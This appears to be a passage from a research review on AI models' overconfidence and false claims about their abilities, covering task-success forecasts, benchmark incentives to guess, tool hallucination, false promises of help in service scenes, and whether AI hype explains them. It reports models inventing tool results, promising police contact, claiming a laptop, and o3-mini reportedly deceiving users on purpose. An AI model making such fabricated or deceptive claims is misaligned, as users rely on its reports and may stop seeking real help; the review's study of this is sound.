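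Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that all their original models had solved and 193 that all had failed, mixed so that each contract had a 50% chance of being solvable. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only the solvable ones would earn $0.50 per contract. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether its code had passed. The researchers also instructed it to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

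Some models became more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and made roughly no profit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not become any better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, and its average forecast was still too high. Every model's average forecast stayed above 50%, even after a run of contracts in which it could not solve half of the tasks.

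The experiment also suggests that the models act on these forecasts. They accepted contracts quite consistently when their stated probability of success was above some threshold, and their choices were roughly rational given those probabilities. They were also cautious, so a small drop in stated confidence could lead them to accept far fewer contracts. If hype does raise a model's stated probability of success, it would probably also change which jobs the model takes on.

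### Forecasts during longer tasks

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked them after every call to forecast again whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would eventually solve, but it also rose slowly on the ones they would fail, so they got better at telling the two apart at first and then became worse at it than when they started. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, substantially reduced its overconfidence. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

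Kaddour and colleagues tested newer models on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote the code, and another copy, which could read files but not run anything, estimated the chance of success. The table compares these estimates with the actual results.

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast for finished code | Calibration gap | AUROC before work began | AUROC for finished code |
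|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 38 points | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 55 points | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 34 points | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the model tell successes from failures, and may have made it slightly worse at this, though with 100 tasks the differences could be chance. One task involved a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the forecast was a 45% chance of success, on the grounds that the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. The second copy raised the forecast to 82% after reading a plausible solution, but the solution failed.

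When Kaddour and colleagues showed the second copy unfinished work, its confidence mostly fell over time, the opposite of what Barkan and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the difference in prompts may matter even more. Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a reviewer to look for signs of confusion. The drop in confidence was not very informative, because it was about as large on successful attempts as on failed ones.

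The same Claude model gave its own work a 17% chance of success near the end and a 61% chance once the code was finished. A fixed belief about its own ability is hard to reconcile with both numbers. Whatever a model has learned about AI from its training text, how someone asks for a forecast can change the answer by tens of percentage points.

Changing the reviewer's instructions from judging the code to finding bugs in it also lowered the forecasts. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the drop was about the same on code that worked (11 points) as on code that didn't (12 points). The instruction lowered its estimates without helping it tell working code from failing code, and general praise of AI might raise estimates in the same indiscriminate way. For the Gemini and Claude models, the drop was larger on failed code, so the instruction may have helped them notice real faults.

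Bias toward their own code does not explain the models' overconfidence either. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own, and the forecasts were too high for every combination of reviewer and author. These results could reflect a general expectation that AI agents succeed, which hype might teach, but they would fit equally well if the models too readily accept code that looks right.

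*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) later found a similar pattern when it tested eight recent models as agents that act through a body, such as a robot's. Before starting, the models generally predicted near-complete success. All eight assessed their performance more accurately afterwards, but still generally overrated it.

Even models' modest ability to tell when they will succeed may not reflect much self-knowledge. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small Qwen2.5 models attempted simulated household tasks several times each. In the first few steps, their confidence separated easy tasks from hard ones well, with an AUROC of about 0.83, but it was much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, with AUROCs of 0.46 and 0.61. A model can separate easy tasks from hard ones by recognising which look hard, which it could have learned from other people's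 writing, but separating attempts at the same task requires it to notice how its own attempt is going.

### Whether memorised solutions inflate confidence

Training text could also raise a model's confidence without praising AI. If a model has seen many textbook problems with their solutions, it may recall an answer and mistake this for an ability to solve similar problems. Kale and Nadadur (2025) argue in *Mirage of Mastery* that this happens.

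Researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that they were confident they could solve, and then to confirm that they could. Each model produced 34 problems per field. The researchers made three altered versions of each problem by swapping technical terms for related ones, translating the instructions into German, French or Spanish, changing the numbers by about 15% and shuffling lists. The model then had to solve each altered problem or declare it infeasible.

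| Model | Altered problems declared infeasible |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% |

Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' original confidence came from memorised solutions. But they inferred the memorisation from the changed judgements and did not check whether the training data contained the original problems or similar ones. Causes other than memorisation could produce the same result.

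The alterations may have broken some of the problems. Changing every number by 15% is harmless in a question about the price of apples, but it can leave a triangle whose angles don't add up to 180°. Kale and Nadadur checked 10% of the altered problems by hand while developing the method, so many faulty ones could have gone unnoticed. The final prompt also offered "infeasible" as an option, while the first one had asked for feasible problems. Some of the original problems might also have failed under the final prompt.

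A changed judgement also doesn't show which judgement was wrong. If the model could have solved both versions, its claim about the original was accurate and its refusal of the altered version understated its ability. If it could solve neither, the first claim was inflated. Distinguishing these cases requires the models' actual success rates on both versions, but the headline figures count only what the models said was feasible.

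Two of the figures are also inconsistent. Kale and Nadadur paired up the four versions of each problem (the original and its three alterations) and measured how often the judgements disagreed. Mistral accepted all the original science problems and declared 96% of the altered ones infeasible, so at least 48% of the pairs must disagree, but the paper reports 34%.

The study is decent evidence that these older models judged feasibility inconsistently, but weak evidence about why. A direct test would use a model with public training data, search that data for each problem, and compare the model's confidence on familiar and unfamiliar problems of equal difficulty. If familiarity explained the differences in confidence, it would be an alternative to the hype explanation, because the text responsible would be worked solutions rather than advertising.

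### How to score "I don't know"

To test a model's implied claims to knowledge, an evaluator has to decide how to score abstentions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of a test from a company that compares AI models, covers more than 40 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
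- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions together. It shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one.
- The net score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and leaves abstentions at zero. It runs from −100 to 100.

As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. If the net score is correct answers minus wrong ones, the model gets 79 out of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9. Its hallucination rate would then be 12 of the 21 questions it doesn't get right, or about 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

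Only about one in eight of Fable's answers is wrong, despite its rate of 57%. A model can also get a low rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the older version of the test in June 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The net score doesn't reward constant refusal, which earns zero.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the first version of the benchmark, reports that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

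### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain such errors without reference to hype in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They argue that pretraining produces false statements even from accurate text, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from saying they don't know. A later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

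The argument about pretraining starts from the fact that anyone can use a language model to sort true statements from false ones, by checking whether the model gives a statement a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The misclassification rate is how often sorting true from false fails on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. A birthday has 364 false dates for each true one, so |V| / |E| is also small. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore state many false ones.

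The paper also estimates how many errors to expect. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from Alan Turing's idea that the share of items that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because training text mentions capitals repeatedly.

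Post-training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most benchmarks score that answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right improves the expected score. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave only a little. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, so they may favor the ones that guess.

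A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess, as it does in the programming contracts. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). AA-Omniscience's net score sets L at 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the question so that models can adjust to it.

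Two OpenAI models were compared on 4,326 factual questions, first without a scoring rule and then with a rule that gave no credit for abstaining and advice to make their best guess.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

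Without a rule, o4-mini would rank higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. The models behaved almost identically with the rule, so their knowledge was evidently about equal and they differed mainly in when they attempted an answer.

Like the models that took on losing contracts, models that were told the penalty for a wrong answer still guessed too often. When a wrong answer deducted 3 or 9 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

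The incentive argument is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different scoring rules, so the size of the effect on training is unknown. Gemini 4's rate of 4% also shows that a developer can train a model to abstain while competing on the same accuracy-based leaderboards as other developers.

### What differences between models suggest about hype

Hype in shared web text is a poor explanation for large differences between models. By AA-Omniscience's definition, o4-mini's hallucination rate on the questions without a scoring rule was 97% and GPT-5-mini's was 25%. The same company released both in 2025, so it seems very unlikely that one was trained on so much more advertising than the other. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models is just as striking. Fable answers more questions correctly, so the ones it misses are probably harder on average, but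 that ought to make it abstain more often.

Hype could still make every model slightly more likely to answer, since slogans like "Learn anything" suggest an assistant that always has an answer. But one sentence of instructions raised GPT-5-mini's share of wrong answers from 21% to 77%, so any such effect must be fairly easy to override, and comparing finished assistants is unlikely to reveal it.

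Hype is a more plausible cause of errors in forecasting task success, because nearly all the models are overconfident. In the programming studies, every developer had overconfident models, as one would expect if the cause were something they all learned from. Advertising is one candidate, since it rarely shows an AI failing. Liu and colleagues list several others, including post-training on human preferences, the length of the tasks, and datasets that contain few failures or expressions of uncertainty. Other kinds of text also show few failures, since programmers mostly publish code that works and textbooks print the solution without the abandoned attempts.

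Task difficulty also affects whether models overestimate or underestimate their own success. The agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested failed about two thirds of the time or more, so their estimates had far more room to be too high than too low. Current models do well on multiple-choice exams, and the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested underestimated their scores on these exams when they had only a description of the test. A model that gave a fairly high estimate for almost every task would produce both results, and hype is only one possible reason for such estimates.

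## Claims about tools and completed actions

A false claim about a tool or an action can do more direct harm than a bad forecast, because people who believe help is coming may stop looking for it.

A model uses a tool by writing text. The developer lists the available tools in the system prompt, along with the inputs each one needs. To look up the weather, the model writes a call that names the weather tool and a city. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation, and the model writes its answer. Nothing in this process stops the model from writing a call to a tool that isn't on the list, or from making up the result.

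Tool hallucination means calling, or claiming to have used, a tool that is absent or never ran. Together with false promises and invented results, this gives four failures to tell apart:

- **Calling an absent tool.** Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, give the example of a model without a clock that is asked for the time in a village and calls a made-up function named get_current_time.
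- **Claiming to have used a tool.** O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, quote a chatbot without internet access that described its code as "tested against another website to ensure functionality".
- **Promising an action that no tool can perform.** The water-park assistants that wrote "I'll notify the police" had no way to contact anyone.
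- **Inventing what a tool returned.** When a user told the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with a tool that didn't exist, it gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

One reply can contain several of these failures. In the restaurant reply, the model also claimed to have used the tool. But a test for one failure can miss another. A program that searches the logs for calls to missing tools won't catch a promise to phone the police, because the model never tried to call a tool.

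### Requests without the right tool

Yin and colleagues built a test around 296 tools from areas such as transport, finance and healthcare. For each tool, ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests that a model could not fulfil without it. In the no-tool test, the user asks for the tool by name, but the system prompt provides no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes the task without naming a tool, and the only one available is irrelevant, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. DeepSeek-R1 judged the replies, and a model passed if it said that it lacked the right tool.

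The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for solving problems with several tools. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination rate, no-tool test | Hallucination rate, distractor test | Score on the trained task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
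| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase comes mainly from the reasoning rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the version without reasoning also learned much less. Its score rose by 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the version with reasoning, so it may have hallucinated less simply because training changed it less.

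Other results support their conclusion better. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also raised both hallucination rates. In eight pairs of models, the version with reasoning did worse on both tests than the version without it. The table shows six of these pairs.

| Model | No-tool test, without → with reasoning | Distractor test, without → with reasoning |
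|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The direction is consistent, but some of the increases are tiny. For Qwen3 8B, the increase on the no-tool test is about four requests out of 296. Model choice matters much more, since Kimi K2 with reasoning hallucinated far less often than Llama 3.1 8B without it.

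The trained Qwen2.5-7B also got better at using tools that did exist. Its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5, and its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the training had gone well.

What changed inside the network is less clear. After the mathematics training, its internal activity stayed much the same on mathematics problems but shifted a lot on tool requests. Yin and colleagues suggest that the training disrupted how the model handles tool requests. But after the training on tools, activity shifted by similar amounts on both kinds of problem, even though this model's hallucination rates had reached 90% and 100%. A disruption specific to tool requests therefore can't be the whole explanation.

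Neither test measures overclaiming alone. In the no-tool test, the user implies that the tool exists, so the result also depends on the model's willingness to correct the user. In the distractor test, the system prompt tells the model that it needs to call functions and never mentions that it may decline. A call to the irrelevant calculator counts as a hallucination even though the calculator is available, so the 100% rate doesn't mean that the model always claimed a tool it lacked. The no-tool test comes closer to measuring such claims.

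The no-tool rate rose from 35% to 90% with the same pretraining and no new advertising in the training data, so the rewards are a more likely cause than promotional text. Each training problem came with the tools needed to solve it, so a reply saying that a tool was missing could never earn a reward. Kalai and colleagues' argument about exams that give no credit for "I don't know" applies here too.

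This leaves the original 35% unexplained. Hype may have contributed to it, or it may have come entirely from the earlier post-training that turned Qwen2.5-7B into an assistant. Rewards can also strengthen a behavior that a model first learned from descriptions, as they did with the Pangolin model's German film reviews.

### Errors after a tool has run

A model can also make false claims when it has the right tool and the tool has worked. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, studied the answers that models write after a tool has returned its result. They took 2,500 conversations that had reached this point and had four small open models write the final reply. This gave 9,163 usable answers. Two language models judged each answer, and GPT-4o then reviewed all the answers that both had marked as faulty, along with a sample of those on which they disagreed. Of the answers in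 the final set of 2,155 faulty ones:

- 32.7% left out information that the user needed
- 29.8% added unsupported elaboration
- 23.3% fell under "Missing Tool"
- 14.2% contradicted the tool's result

Ivanov and colleagues define Missing Tool as an answer that refers to an action or ability none of the available tools can supply. If the 2,155 answers were all the faulty ones, about 5.5% of all answers would be Missing Tool. But that figure is unreliable. GPT-4o reviewed only 15% of the disagreements between the first two judges, so some faulty answers are probably missing. The judges' instructions also defined Missing Tool differently, as adding facts that the tool's result didn't support, with no mention of absent tools. The 23.3% therefore probably includes many invented facts, and we can't treat it as the rate at which models claim tools they lack.

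The published definition is still useful because it covers offers. To create examples of Missing Tool, Ivanov and colleagues had language models add a sentence about an unavailable tool or service to a correct answer. In one example, an assistant that can only check the weather reports a sunny day and then asks, "Would you like me to book a restaurant with outdoor seating for you?" The question implies that the assistant can make bookings, and the user may not find out otherwise until after saying yes.

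People sometimes disagree about whether such an offer is an error. When ten reviewers checked a sample of the dataset, they agreed with 90% of the Missing Tool labels, the lowest rate for any category. Most of their disagreements over the correct answers were also about offers to do more.

### Promises of help

Lee's study of assistants in protective roles shows how much the situation can affect these claims. It covered eight models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5, and open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. In mid-2026, each model responded to each of 17 scenes 100 times, for a total of 13,600 sessions. In the service scenes, the system prompt made the model an assistant at a place such as a bar or a library. The model had no tools, and the prompt did not describe what it could do.

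Most scenes came in two versions. In one, a single person described what had happened and asked for help. In the other, the people involved argued in the conversation. Lee counted any reply in which the model claimed or offered to do something it couldn't do. "Do you want me to call the staff?" counted because the model couldn't call them, but telling the user to call the staff did not count.

The table gives the percentage of replies with such a claim in ten of the scenes.

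| Scene | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Grok | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant table dispute, one person | 0 | 17 | 0 | 4 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Restaurant table dispute, both people | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 86 |
| Injury from a dog in a park, both people | 91 | 100 | 0 | 35 | 100 | 37 | 100 | 99 |
| Library book dispute, both people | 92 | 100 | 31 | 33 | 60 | 0 | 96 | 3 |
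| Water-park assault, one person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 37 | 73 | 0 |
| Water-park assault, both people | 100 | 100 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Coffee burn on a flight, passenger and crew member | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 35 | 98 | 23 |
| Partner conflict, one person | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner conflict with a blade, both people | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 | 6 |
| Partner conflict with an improvised weapon, both people | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40 | 5 |

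Excluding the flight, six service scenes had several speakers. Across eight models, the rate was at least 90% in 34 of the 48 scene-model combinations. When one person described the same events, the rate was at least 90% in only 9. In the partner-conflict scenes, the rate was 10% or less in 21 of 24 combinations, even though those scenes included some of the worst injuries.

Lee's explanation has two parts. First, a model infers what it can do from its job title, so an assistant at a restaurant acts as if it could call the manager. Second, post-training teaches models to be helpful everywhere. For recognised dangers such as domestic violence, it also teaches them what to do when they can't act, which is to refer people to a crisis line. In other situations, they still try to help but have no trained response for when they can't act, so they invent one.

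Lee presents this as an interpretation and did not test it directly, but some of the results fit it well. When one person described a conflict with a partner, every model mentioned a crisis line in at least 76% of its replies, and none claimed to have taken action.

The results fit less well when both partners were present. In the scene with the blade, GPT, Grok, Llama, Qwen and Mistral never mentioned a crisis line, yet each made false claims in at most 6% of its replies. Gemini mentioned one most often, in 65% of its replies, and also had the highest rate of false claims, at 40%. If post-training kept false claims low in this scene, it must have worked by something other than teaching models to refer people to crisis lines.

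GPT-5.6's results are also hard to explain. When both people spoke, it never made false claims about the injury from the dog but always made them in the restaurant dispute. Lee suggests that models may have trained responses for some situations within a setting and not for others. That may be true, but developers don't publish enough about their training data for anyone to check, and the idea could explain almost any pattern of results.

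The flight scene also needs a separate explanation. Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly left physical help to the crew member, but Grok claimed in every reply to give care itself, for example by applying a cold compress. Lee thinks Grok was treating the scene as role-play, which would be different from being mistaken about its abilities.

The pattern may come more from models imitating human staff than from missing safety training. A restaurant worker can fetch the manager when two customers argue over a table. A quarrel between partners usually has no manager or security guard nearby, so a model has less to promise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because each version of a scene had only one wording. The versions with several speakers also included extra instructions about the reply format, which may have affected the rates.

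A general belief that AI is very capable can't explain these results on its own. In the restaurant dispute, GPT-5.6 never made a false claim when one person spoke and always made one when both did, though its training data was the same in both cases. Hype could make a model somewhat more likely to promise help in general, but that effect would be hard to see next to differences this large.

### When users expect a missing feature

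False claims about tools also occur in ordinary use. O'Brien and colleagues studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free chatbot from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not search the web, run code or remember earlier conversations. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations containing Python code, then read the likely candidates themselves. They found 450 conversations in which the user seemed to assume the chatbot had a feature it lacked. The table shows the four most common assumptions.

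| What the user expected | Conversations | Share with an explicit refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% |
| Doing calculations like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% |
| Producing images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% |

Of all 450 conversations, 30.7% contained an explicit refusal. In the others, the chatbot sometimes answered with a caveat, wrote a program for the user to run, or did a sum without saying how, so the lack of a refusal doesn't mean that it made a false claim. The researchers found refusals by searching for set phrases such as "I am unable to", so they will have missed some.

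The chatbot seems to have refused least often when success was easiest to fake. It could write a plausible summary of a page it had never seen, but it couldn't produce a picture in a text window. Part of the difference in refusals arises because the researchers left out conversations where the user seemed happy to receive a program instead of a picture or a result, which made refusals look more common for pictures and code.

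The individual cases show how a false claim can develop. One user asked the chatbot to remind them to call someone in two days. It replied that it had set the reminder for 2pm, a time the user hadn't mentioned. Another user asked for the contents of a log file. The chatbot first explained correctly that it couldn't see any files, but after more requests it made up a log, a program to read it and the program's output. When a third user insisted that the chatbot could give the output of some code, it offered to "run a simulation of the code in my environment".

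In each of these cases, the user's request already assumed the ability, and the chatbot went along with it. Advertising might therefore cause overclaims without entering the training data. OpenAI began giving paying GPT-4 users a tool for running Python in 2023, and someone who had read an accurate advertisement for it could reasonably expect GPT-4 to run code in WildChat's chatbot as well. O'Brien and colleagues did not study where users' expectations came from, so this is only a possibility. If this is right, removing advertising from the training data would not prevent such overclaims.

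False compliance may also prolong users' mistaken beliefs. Among IP addresses with requests to read a web page, 18% had such requests in more than one conversation. None had repeat requests for images. Users may have learned from the obvious failures with images but missed the hidden ones with web pages. But the same pattern could also arise if users who saw an obvious failure were more likely to stop using the chatbot.

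The chatbot's models are now very old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. Lee found that in mid-2026 models still promised actions they couldn't take, at least when a system prompt gave them a job but didn't describe what they could do.

Very long conversations may be a particular risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly been harmed psychologically by using chatbots. Where the logs identified the chatbot, it was usually GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages for 28 behaviours, including chatbots misrepresenting their abilities, for example by claiming to perform physical tasks or promising to keep information private.

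The logs don't give a reliable rate for this behaviour. In a hand-checked sample of 20 messages, the language model had flagged 14 as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities, but human reviewers agreed with only 5 of those flags. The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. The labels were much more accurate for chatbots presenting themselves as sentient, and reviewers confirmed 13 of 14 flagged messages. Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, but that figure covers claims to have feelings or consciousness, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of false claims about abilities.

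Moore and colleagues also found that chatbots were about 1.3 times as likely to misrepresent their abilities soon after a user had treated them as a person. The size of this effect is uncertain because the labels were so inaccurate. An increase would fit a model that continues whatever character the conversation has established. The 19 people were chosen because something had gone badly wrong, so their conversations are not typical.

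### Laptops, blazers and human text

The strangest of these claims suggest where they come from. Transluce, an AI research organisation, tested a version of o3 before its release in 2025 and reported, in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote, that it "frequently fabricates actions it took to fulfill user requests" and defended the fabrications at length when challenged. o3 invented a laptop on which it claimed to run code, much as the vending-machine Claude promised to wear a blazer for deliveries. In Lee's flight scene, Gemma told a passenger with a burn that it would "gently fan your arm with my hand".

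AI marketing is a poor explanation for these details. An advertisement might say that a chatbot can run code, but it has no reason to say that the chatbot owns a laptop or has hands. Ordinary human writing is full of references to both. Programmers on forums, for example, describe running code on their own machines. On the persona selection model, the assistant is a character built partly from such people, so it may also claim to have possessions and a body like theirs. When a WildChat user pointed out that the chatbot had miscounted the parameters in a neural network, it replied that "Manual calculations are prone to human error", an excuse that makes sense only for a person.

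Models' claims to have run code also resemble programmers' posts in form. Both use the first person and the past tense, as in "I ran this and got 42". Product pages mostly describe what a product can do, in the third person. A model that learned from them might wrongly say that it can run code, but it would need a further step to say that it just did.

Human text is a weaker explanation for claims that would suit either a person or a product. "I have set a reminder" could come from a secretary or from an advertisement for a voice assistant. A claim to have read a web page could come from a colleague's email or from a transcript of a chatbot that had web access. We can't tell from the wording alone which text the model learned from.

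Some false reports may be deliberate rather than the result of a mistaken self-image. Halstead and Westover describe requests that led OpenAI's o3-mini to claim that it had done work beyond its abilities. In one, the user told it to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result. Halstead and Westover report that the model's private reasoning on such requests frequently showed that it was deceiving the user on purpose. They suspect that this resulted from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before answering, but they also suggest other hypotheses and experiments to distinguish between them.

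It is difficult to judge intent from a model's written reasoning. But if o3-mini's reasoning did indicate that it had not done the work, then advertising and human forum posts had not given it a false picture of what it had done, and a more accurate picture of its own abilities would not have prevented the false report.

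## Telling the effect of hype from other causes

A direct test of the hype hypothesis would train models on different amounts of promotional or enthusiast text about AI and count their capability claims. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one, though a few studies come close.

Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI and kept post-training the same, but they measured moral choices rather than claims about ability. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona* tested whether documents about a named model change how that model acts. After training on documents stating that Qwen3 believes something false, Qwen3-32B acted on that belief to a moderate degree when doing so was harmless, and much less when it would hurt the user. Putting the same statement in the prompt had no effect. Repeating the experiment with documents stating that Qwen3 has an ability it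 lacks would be a small test of the hype hypothesis.

Others have raised the question without testing it. *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026) argues that training data contains both promotional material about AI and technical criticism of it, and that the style of a prompt determines which a model draws on. If so, a question phrased like an advertisement should get a more boastful answer than the same question phrased like a bug report. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asks whether models' views of AI rest on what the models can do or on what people have written, and suggests testing this by withholding published risk estimates from training. Researchers could also withhold product pages and check whether models' claims about their own abilities change.

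### What each cause predicts

Without a direct test, the best evidence for a cause is a pattern that only that cause predicts. The predictions in this table are inferences from how each cause would work, and several causes could operate at once.

| Cause | Base model | After post-training | Across developers | When the system prompt lists the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hype | Overclaims when the speaker is an AI, and less when it is a person | Weaker, unless post-training rewards the claims | Similar, because companies crawl much the same web | Fewer false tool claims, but forecasts of success stay too high |
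| Human first-person text | Overclaims whoever is speaking, including claims to a body or a laptop | Weaker, but returns when the assistant has a human job | Similar | Fewer false tool claims, but some human details remain |
| Rewards for guessing | Wrong answers, but no trained preference for guessing | More guesses and fewer abstentions | Varies with how each company scores answers | Little change on factual questions |
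| Rewards for pleasing the user | No effect | Overclaims mostly when the user expects the ability | Varies with each company's preference data | Fewer, but a persistent user can bring them back |
| Inherited chat transcripts | Little effect, unless the crawl contains transcripts | Overclaims in another assistant's words | Similar among models trained on the same assistant's answers | Fewer, unless the inherited phrases have become a habit |
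| Missing information about the deployment | Claims fit whatever setting the prompt suggests | Errors in both directions | Similar when the prompts are similar | Most errors about tools disappear |

The effects of hype are hardest to separate from those of ordinary human writing, because all developers' pretraining data contains both. One way to separate them would be to give a base model the start of a conversation in which someone asks for help, and change only whether the helper is an AI or a human expert. If the AI promises more than the expert, text about AI is the likelier cause. If both promise the same amount, ordinary human writing would be enough to explain the AI's promises.

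Similar claims from different companies' models are weaker evidence for an effect of hype than they may seem, because the models also have similar abilities. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy between subjects was specific to one model. Even perfectly accurate forecasts of the models' own abilities would therefore be similar, so researchers have to compare the errors in the forecasts across developers.

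Developers also share some incentives because they compete on the same benchmarks, most of which reward guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people comparing answers often prefer confident ones to hedged ones, and automated raters trained on their choices learn the same preference. Language models used as judges can also reward bluster. Kalai and colleagues note that they sometimes mark long, wrong answers to mathematics problems as correct.

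An experiment shows that rewards can change how often a model claims to know something without any change to its pretraining text. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) started with Qwen3-8B, which rarely abstained even on questions it got wrong. Further training gave it full reward for either a correct answer or an explicit "I don't know", and none for a wrong answer. It then abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions, and on 27.5% in GPQA, a set of hard science questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. But the experiment doesn't show where Qwen3-8B's original habit of guessing came from, since a strong enough reward could also override a habit learned from hype.

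Researchers could test whether a model is trying to please the user by keeping its tools the same and changing what the user expects. For example, "You can't open links, can you?" and "Read this link for me" both concern an ability the model lacks. If hype in the training data is the cause, the model should make roughly the same claim in both cases, but if it is trying to please the user, it should answer the first honestly and the second with a false claim. Lee cites earlier work showing that training on preferences strengthens models' tendency to adapt to what users believe.

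The evidence that models learn to misidentify their developer from other chatbots' transcripts is ambiguous. When Krishna and Jain got models to name the wrong developer, most of them named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Like other wrong names, these could come from transcripts in the training data or from web text about the best-known chatbots.

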